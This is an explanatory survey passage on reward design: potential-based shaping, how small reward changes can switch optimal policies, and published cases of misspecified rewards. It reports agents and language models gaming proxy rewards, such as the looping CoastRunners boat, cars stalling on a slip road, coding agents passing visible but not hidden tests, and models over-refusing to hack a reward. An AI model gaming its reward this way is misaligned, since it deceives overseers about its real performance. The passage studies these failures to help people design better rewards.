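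Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and going from the last position to the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns a net 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever.

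The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for every move back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as two moves did before the designer added hints. We can describe the hints by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. If the goal also has a potential of 9, every route from the first position to the goal gains 9 points from the hints, however much the bicycle wanders.

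Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer may give each situation s any potential Φ(s), and adds this reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies are then the same as before. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over a run, with discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

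The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and a last term, which discounting shrinks to zero if the run never ends. The agent can't influence its starting situation, so all policies gain or lose the same amount. The value of every action in a situation s falls by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same holds for nearly optimal policies.

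An agent can earn shaping reward by going round in a loop, but never more than it would earn by reaching the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the explanation, sometimes given for the result, that loops earn no shaping reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every situation has a potential of −10, except the goal, which has 0. Each step that does not reach the goal earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so circling forever earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that walks straight to the goal also gets 10, because the last step earns 10 and discounting reduces that by exactly as much as the earlier steps add.

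The rule needs care when a run can end in several ways, because the last term may then depend on what the agent did. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives the pit a potential of 3 and everywhere else 0. Falling into the pit now earns 3 extra points, so it becomes worthwhile. The usual precaution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run can end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, with this precaution, all runs that fail to reach the goal get the same return if the only real reward is there, so the agent cannot tell from its returns that one attempt got closer than another. The paper's method instead keeps non-zero potentials at the end, which biases the policy while the agent explores, and recovers the correct optimum in a later stage.

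Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that gets no hints but starts with the potentials as its first guesses of the action values. This safe kind of hint therefore influences where the agent looks first but does little to change the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing about the environment, potential-based shaping is the only addition that is sure to leave the best policy unchanged, apart from the scaling and constants already described. A designer who knows the environment can safely make other changes, such as lowering the reward for an action that is already the worst choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

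### Changing only the discount factor

The best policy can also switch when every reward stays the same. In the corridor with c = 0.01, if γ is slightly below 1, walking forever has a finite value of c/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Walk to the goal | Never finish | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 1.009 | 1.000 | Walk to the goal |
| 0.991 | 1.018 | 1.111 | Never finish |

The agent should stop walking and collect its 1 point only if that is worth more than all the future step rewards it gives up. With c = 0.01, the two are equal at γ = 100/101, or about 0.9901. The best policy therefore reaches the goal at γ = 0.990 but never does at γ = 0.991, a difference many designers would treat as a technical setting.

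A time limit can also change the best policy. In Russell and Norvig's grid, an agent that starts in the third square of the bottom row with only three steps remaining has to go up, because no other route can reach the +1 exit in time. With 100 steps remaining, it has time to go left.

### Values move smoothly while actions jump

Xu proves that these examples follow a general pattern. The first half of the result is reassuring. If no reward changes by more than δ, then no optimal action value changes by more than

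δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the change can add at most 0.01 to the first step, 0.009 to the second after discounting, 0.0081 to the third and so on. These add up to the limit of 0.1.

Dividing by 1 − γ only makes sense if γ is below 1. Without discounting, the best total in the corridor jumps from 1 to infinity as c rises above zero. A small change in the policy can also make the total jump while the reward stays fixed. Suppose an agent can stay in a room for 0 points or leave for 1 point. If it leaves with any fixed probability above zero at each step, it will eventually collect the point, but if the probability is exactly zero, it never will. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that jumps of this kind occur only at policies that give some action zero probability.

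The second half of Xu's result is that if two actions tie for best in some situation, then for either action there is a reward arbitrarily close to the original that makes it the only best choice. If the run ends right after the choice, the designer can do this by adding a tiny bonus to that action. In a longer run, the bonus would also raise the value of every earlier action that leads to this situation, and might change those choices too.

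To avoid this, Xu works backwards. The proof starts from the action values, raises one of the tied values by a small amount ε, and asks which reward would produce exactly those values. The answer comes from rearranging the usual equation for an optimal action value:

reward = value of the action − γ × expected value of the best next action

Suppose the tied actions are both worth 5 and we raise the value of one by ε = 0.01, to 5.01. With γ = 0.9, an earlier action that always leads to this situation would gain 0.009, so we lower its reward by 0.009 to keep its value the same. No reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)ε, which is 0.019 here. As ε shrinks, the new reward gets as close to the old one as we like, but the action we raised remains the only best one.

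A small change in the reward can switch the best policy even if the policy chooses at random between tied actions. A policy that chooses evenly among ten equally good answers gives each a probability of 10%. If one answer then receives a tiny bonus, the best policy gives it a probability of 100%.

The theorem also implies that a small change can replace the best action only with one that was nearly as good. Each action's value can change by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the best if it leads by more than 2δ/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.01, this means a lead of more than 0.2 when γ = 0.9, and more than 2 when γ = 0.99. Agents that plan further ahead are therefore less protected against such changes, at least in the worst case.

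In many tasks, the jump also affects only a few situations. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes an optimal policy as a map divided into regions, each with its own best action. In problems such as stock control, the border between two regions is often a simple threshold. Suppose the hospital robot returns to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20%. A slightly larger penalty for running flat might raise that threshold to 21%. A robot at 20.5% would then return to its charger instead of carrying on, but a robot at 60% would act as before, so overall behaviour would barely change. The corridor is different because the tie is at the first choice, which decides everything that follows.

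### Making the choice gradual

One way to remove the jump is to reward the agent for being unpredictable. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero when one action is certain, and about 0.69 when two actions are equally likely. In entropy regularisation, the agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, where α is called the temperature. The best policy is then a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(value/α).

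Suppose action B starts out worth 0.01 less than action A, and a small edit makes it worth 0.01 more.

| Temperature α | Chance of B before | Chance of B after |
|---|---|---|
| None (always take the best action) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the edit that used to reverse the choice completely now shifts it by 5 percentage points. Xu proves a general limit. If no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any action in any situation changes by at most

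δ / (2α(1 − γ))

For a single choice with no later steps, γ is 0. The edit in the table could raise B's reward by 0.01 and lower A's by 0.01, so δ is 0.01. With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.01/0.2, or 5 percentage points, which is almost exactly the change in the last row.

The guarantee weakens quickly for agents that plan ahead. With γ = 0.99 and the same α, the formula gives 500 percentage points, which is no restriction. To get back to 5 percentage points, the designer would have to raise α to 10, and an agent choosing between two actions would then pick the worse one 47.5% of the time, even if it were worth a whole point less. Xu's limit covers the worst case, so the actual change may be much smaller, but a designer cannot count on that.

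Smoothness also has a drawback. At α = 0.1, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.1 picks the worse one 27% of the time. That hardly matters if the actions are different wordings of the same answer, but it matters a great deal if the worse action is dangerous and the reward slightly understates how bad it is. Xu adds that a language model trained this way may write less decisive answers and sometimes fabricate content that the reward penalises too lightly.

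Under entropy regularisation, multiplying all rewards by the same factor is no longer harmless. If the designer multiplies them by 10 but leaves α alone, the gap of 0.1 becomes 1 and the chance of the worse action falls from 27% to 0.005%. Potential-based shaping remains safe because it lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount. The penalty for departing from a reference policy, which made the choice among the three chatbots gradual, works similarly to entropy regularisation.

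### What the reward leaves out at a tie

Two kinds of behaviour are tied when they score the same under the stated reward. Near a tie, switching from one to the other barely changes the score, but it may greatly worsen outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts too little.

In the grid world, the long way and the shortcut tie at a step reward of about −0.0448. Suppose a fall into the bad exit should score −10, but the designer wrote −1. The shortcut makes a fall 9.6 percentage points more likely, and each fall is 9 points worse than the designer's number. The shortcut is therefore 0.86 points worse on the true reward, nearly as much as the good exit is worth, even though both routes get the same training score. Similarly, the hospital robot's switch from the corridor to the lobby barely changes the total but causes five times as many bumps.

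Single-number rewards hide trade-offs, and small changes in them can greatly change behaviour. Each problem would be easier to manage without the other. If the reward included everything the designer cared about, with the right weights, a switch between two nearly tied policies would do little harm, because the policies would be almost equally good. If behaviour changed only gradually, the designer could adjust a weight a little at a time and watch for side effects. When both problems occur together, an edit that hardly affects the score can make behaviour much worse.

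A proposition by Xu makes part of this precise. It treats the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose an agent has learned an optimal policy for the training reward, but in some situation it actually reaches, another action is just as good by that reward and better on the missing part. Then the policy is not optimal for the true reward, because switching to that action would increase the missing part without reducing the training reward.

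Xu's example is a set of tests by Fu and colleagues (2025) on language models trained to solve mathematics problems. The training rewarded correct answers but not following the user's other instructions, such as a required format. One model with 7 billion parameters went from 13.6% to 28.4% correct, while the share of its answers that followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The other three models changed in the same directions, though in one of them that share fell by less than half a percentage point. These results are good evidence that training can make models worse at things the reward doesn't measure. But rewarding correct answers was a large change, and the models may have got worse at following instructions gradually, so the tests don't show that a small change in the reward can cause a sudden switch.

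Many switches are harmless or useful. Nothing is lost if a model says "large" where it used to say "big". When several answers are equally correct, designers can use a very small bonus to make the model choose the one in the right format without making its answer any less correct.

### Whether ties are common enough to matter

Two action values that each depend on dozens of weights and probabilities will almost never be exactly equal. In the corridor, the first tie occurs at c = −2/9, and a designer who picked c at random would almost certainly miss it.

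A small change in the reward can switch the best policy even when two policies are only nearly tied. In the corridor, a change of 0.01 in c can do this whenever c starts within 0.01 of −2/9. How often this happens depends on the size of the edits and the number of near-ties in the task. A designer who makes many edits to a reward with many terms is more likely to switch the best policy at some point than one who makes a single edit.

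Xu has a stronger reply for language models, whose training often uses pass-or-fail rewards. Every solution that ends with the correct answer gets the same reward, whether its working is clear, rambling or false, so exact ties are normal. A reward with finer grades would break many of these ties, but the grades would then determine which solution scores highest, so their accuracy would matter more.

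Xu's theorem is about the best policy, not about how training settles a tie. A training run starts from an existing model and changes it in small steps, using random samples of its answers. If two styles of working earn the same reward, the model may keep the style it started with, or it may drift because the random samples push it slightly one way or the other. Xu suggests that this noise explains some of the differences developers see between training runs with the same settings.

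### Xu's test on a large model

Xu also tested a reward change in practice, using a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training data had prompts on safety, human values and general topics, and each kind had its own reward model. Xu trained two copies on the same data in the same proportions. The only difference was a "slight modification" to the safety reward model. The two copies performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data.

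In another comparison, Xu kept all three reward models and removed about 200 prompts from the training data. Human annotators had found these prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal, so different rewards may have favoured different responses to them. The resulting model also differed markedly from the first.

These results are consistent with sudden switches, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. Xu does not report how large the modification to the safety reward model was. The theorem covers only small changes in the scores, and changing a few training examples might alter the scores by 0.01 on most prompts or by several points on some. Xu also reports no repeated runs. If noise alone can make two runs with the same reward diverge, some or all of the difference between the copies could be due to noise. Training each version five times would show how much copies trained with the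 same reward normally differ.

Even a large and reliable difference would not prove that the policy jumped, because behaviour might respond to the reward smoothly but steeply. To tell a jump from a steep change, a researcher could train models with a quarter, half and three quarters of the modification and see whether most of the change in behaviour happens between two neighbouring versions. Xu acknowledges in an appendix that the theory's predictions have not yet been systematically tested.

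## Reinforcement learning cases where the reward definition went wrong

Xu's theorem shows that a small change in a reward can switch the best policy. It does not establish how often this happens when people write rewards for actual tasks, or how often a wrong weight is the cause of a faulty reward. A designer can also leave out an objective, measure the wrong thing or make a coding mistake.

### A boat race and a reversed sign

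*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

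The reward was wrong because it used points as a substitute for finishing the race. A bonus for finishing would have fixed this only if it was worth more than the points the agent could collect by staying in the lagoon.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report a plain error. They were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model then trained on this reward:

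R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model now gives the text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. The second term penalizes drifting from ordinary language, and β sets the penalty's strength.

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. If R had simply become −R, the penalty would have turned into a bonus for strange text, and the model would probably have written gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two flips cancelled out in that term, so the model was in effect maximising

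−r − β log(π/ρ)

The model still wrote natural language, but it wrote the kind of text people liked least. The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers noticed only after training had finished because they had been asleep.

Multiplying a reward by −1 makes the worst policy the best, so this case is an example of a very large change in the reward, even if the edit to the code was small. It shows how much damage a coding slip can do.

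The same paper also describes a reward that left out an objective. When people judged summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, and 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. A version that first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but only 20 of 30 news summaries and 11 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. Leaving copying out of the instructions favoured accuracy over original wording.

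### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues studied such faults systematically. They used four simulations:

- In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few self-driving cars that share a highway with simulated human drivers.
- In the pandemic simulation, it tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules each day for a population based on data from Austin, Texas.
- In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
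- In the video game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes experiments with nine faulty proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward. Agents of different sizes were trained on each proxy and scored on the true reward. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. In the table, a misweighting has the right measures but the wrong weights, an ontological fault has the wrong measures, and a scope fault applies a measure to too small an area.

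| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
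| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, the reward was based on average speed instead of commute time. Cars on a slip road had to merge onto a busy highway. Small agents learned to merge their cars, which slowed the others slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

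A made-up example shows why this raises the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it waits for ten minutes, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed during the wait rises to 22.5 metres per second, but the average trip takes 100 seconds because the waiting driver needs 640. A longer wait would increase the average trip time further without lowering the average speed during the wait.

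In the pandemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on health and the economy. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because the proxy ignored how politically unpopular strict rules are when the public can see few signs of illness. Some people would call the larger agent's policy better, depending on how much they think that unpopularity should count.

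The fall was gradual in the glucose simulation. The larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient with little money and used the total cost of treatment as the true reward, with $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, but the larger agents used so much more that their treatment cost more overall.

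In Riverraid, agents penalized for shooting did not fail in this way. Larger agents shot less, but they also flew better and survived longer. They earned points for passing checkpoints, so the true reward, the game score, did not fall.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than increasing model size. In the traffic simulation, they let agents control acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, as can happen when policies have nearly equal proxy rewards. In the pandemic simulation, more frequent testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect.

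Most of these proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even for agents that scored badly on it, so a designer could not easily have spotted them by checking the correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often a detector gave a harmful policy a higher alarm score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. In the merging case, their three detectors reached 53%, 55% and 71%. The detectors did better on some other tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one task.

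### Why wrong weights did less harm

As agents grew, the true reward fell in only one of the four misweighting cases, but in three of the four cases with ontological faults and in the single case with a scope fault. This is evidence against the idea that a slightly wrong weight usually makes behaviour worse. It is consistent with the hospital example, where every bump penalty from 2 to 9 led to the same route.

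Nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and some could be classified differently. Leaving out political cost is classed as an ontological fault, but it could also be treated as a misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero. On that count, two of the five misweightings did harm, compared with two of the three remaining ontological faults.

Misweighting also looks less harmless in Pan and colleagues' other results than in the table. The Riverraid misweighting did no harm as agents grew larger, but when they trained for longer, both rewards rose at first and then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. In the tests of detectors, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Among policies trained on misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 were problematic on one road network and 9 of 12 on another. Those labels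 are relative to other policies, so they do not show that 70% of misweighted agents were dangerous.

A more basic limit is that Pan and colleagues varied the agent and kept each faulty reward fixed, so the sudden falls happened at certain model sizes, not at certain reward weights. An agent too small to find a trick that raises its reward behaves acceptably, and a slightly larger one finds the trick. This is a danger for anyone who tests a reward on a small model and then trains a large one. But this jump differs from the one in Xu's theorem, where the agent always finds the best policy and the reward changes. Testing premise 4 directly would require keeping the agent the same and raising the penalty for lane changes a little at a time.

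### Repeating the experiments

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused three of the four simulations and trained each agent five times with different random seeds. They compared the results with a base policy that had not been trained on the proxy, such as a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

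| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In all three, training on the proxy was worse than not training at all, so Pan and colleagues' results are unlikely to have come from a few unlucky runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also explain how a sensible-looking proxy can have this effect. Among ordinary drivers, high average speed goes with short commutes, so speed seems a good measure. But ordinary drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so the designer can't tell from their behaviour what happens when a car does.

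In the glucose simulation, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and the patient's health as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, with health as the true reward and a proxy that puts more emphasis on saving money on insulin. Both groups found that an agent trained on one reward did badly on the other, as we would expect when two objectives conflict. Choosing which reward to call the true one means deciding how to make the trade-off, and a hospital can't learn from either experiment which decision is right.

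### Whether larger models exploit rewards more

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as models grew. Experiments with language models in 2026 give mixed results.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking appeared in its coding tasks only above a certain model size. Its measure of hacking was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion.

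*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. It compared agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap, though it never reached zero.

The difference likely arises because a coding agent can pass every visible test by writing good software, and so earn the same top score as it would with a trick. A stronger model can do this more often. In the merging case, the honest policy scored lower than the trick, so a more capable agent had an incentive to abandon it.

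Real improvement and reward hacking can occur together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, using a weak grader that checked answers against a list of criteria. A panel of other graders rated the larger models' answers higher. But the weak grader kept giving new credit that the panel rejected, and the amount of this credit grew at a comparable rate at all three model sizes.

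Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied both the reward and the model. The models were given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The first reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The second also checked for keywords from a correct answer. A much larger model compared the quality of the results, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the quality before reinforcement learning.

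| Parameters | Answers judged to be hacking, first reward | Average change in quality, second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | +0.22 |

Larger models hacked the first reward less, although refusing earned a high reward at every size. Perhaps training had not moved the larger models as far from their original behaviour. Even so, the largest model's answers became worse in 54.9% of comparisons, and average quality fell by 0.64 points. The second reward added a rough measure of the objective that the first had left out, and this made average quality rise at every size.

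Making the reward more detailed did not always reduce hacking. A third reward added a term that used keywords to check whether the model had described the image correctly, but a model could earn it by mentioning the right objects. For the smallest model, hacking rose from 25.5% under the second reward to 27.7% under the third.

### How experts fit a reward to one algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. It then studied what can go wrong with this method in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

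Food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values. They ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the agent's estimates.

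One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs per setting, agents averaged about 94,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 but about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Switching to a different algorithm had much the same effect. Booth and colleagues compared 107 reward functions under four algorithms, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. They call a reward overfitted when it does better than another reward with the algorithm or settings used to develop it, but worse across a wider range of them. A designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm succeeds may have found numbers that suit that algorithm, and a colleague who reuses them with another may get a useless agent.

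They also gave the task to 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The simplest correct reward gives 1 point for each step without hunger. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from it, but 97% of participants added hints or penalties.

Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. One of these rewards was −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Its best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever, even though ranking "neither" above "hungry and thirsty" seems sensible.

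Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water and the agent becomes thirsty just after its first meal. Walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, eating earns 1, and walking back hungry and thirsty earns −9, for a total of −5.3. Drinking for the same 19 steps earns up to 5.7. With the other numbers unchanged, the expert would have had to lower the 0.3 to below −0.8 to make the trip worthwhile, so the reward was far from making the two choices equal.

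Only the weights are at fault here, since the four numbers cover every combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues attribute this to a habit they saw in 83% of participants, who ranked the states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The bicycle agent rode in circles because its designers had also overlooked this.

The other main result is that 15 of 22 experts overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues retested every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a case as overfitting if a discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the three. One participant tried a reward that led to 138,092 fed steps under an algorithm called DDQN, then submitted another that led to 1,031. The criterion is rather generous, because one algorithm was enough. It also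 doesn't account for which algorithm the participant had chosen, so some of these people may have submitted the best reward for their own set-up.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and uses the results to choose and revise the best one. In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

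That spread shows how much the definition can matter, although some of it may be noise between training runs. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and revisions mainly changed the weights, but the improvements shrank with each round. The researchers think this is because changing the weights adds little once the terms are in place. Like Pan and colleagues' table, this suggests that the choice of terms often matters more than their exact weights.

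High scores did not guarantee good behaviour either. The researchers studied simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the researchers judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand that scored about as well. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked in place. Since these programs involved no learning, the benchmark's reward was at fault, and not only how the agents had learned.

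In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark reward but poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. An agent trained only on the scratching score is not penalized for pressing too hard.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A faulty reward can also change behaviour slowly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentions.

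One of the rewards OpenAI used in training was meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers with words for creatures over answers to the same problems without them. The reward was faulty because these words had come to count as playfulness.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the setting was off. Some of the model's answers had become training examples for later stages, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too.

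## Merging several rewards in language-model training

The reward for a nerdy style was only one of several that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning usually merges different judgements into one number in three steps:

1. Many people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer fits one reward model to all their choices.
2. The developer adds the reward model's score to other rewards, such as a point for a correct result or for staying under a length limit.
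3. The training algorithm compares each answer's total with the totals of other answers to the same prompt, and rescales the differences.

### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when the people whose choices it is trained on want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a person's income or the instructions they received.

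Suppose a company asks people to compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. From best to worst, 60% of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of people who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

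Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by the average in the last column, a voting rule called the Borda count. B therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to both of the others. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These scores predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

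The error arises because no set of three scores can reproduce all the percentages. In the best fit, each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins only in total, across all its opponents. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual total wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

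B may be a sensible choice here, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the company had compared only A and B, the reward model would have scored A higher. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%, below A's 60%.

Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose a paragraph about the grants makes an answer 1 point worse for each of these users and 50 points better for each of the other 20%. The paragraph adds 9.2 points per student on average, but answers that include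 it lose 80% of the comparisons, so training removes it.

A better algorithm could not recover an answer's average value from the same data. If half of users prefer an answer by 3 points and the other half prefer the alternative by 1, the choices split evenly. They also split evenly if half prefer the answer by 1 point and the other half prefer the alternative by 3, although the answer is then worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that counting strength of feeling is also risky, because it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a reward model does rank answers by their average value if the differences between people amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer.

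The hidden context can also be the objective behind each choice. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some choices reflect which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on versions of this data and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
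|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, because helpfulness could make up for harmfulness. The effect may be weaker with the original labels, where the type of prompt largely indicated which criterion applied. To address this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the examples by the other criterion before training.

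They also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide when the two criteria disagree. In the better of two versions, judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, and agreement about helpfulness was 66.2%.

### Normalising the total within a group

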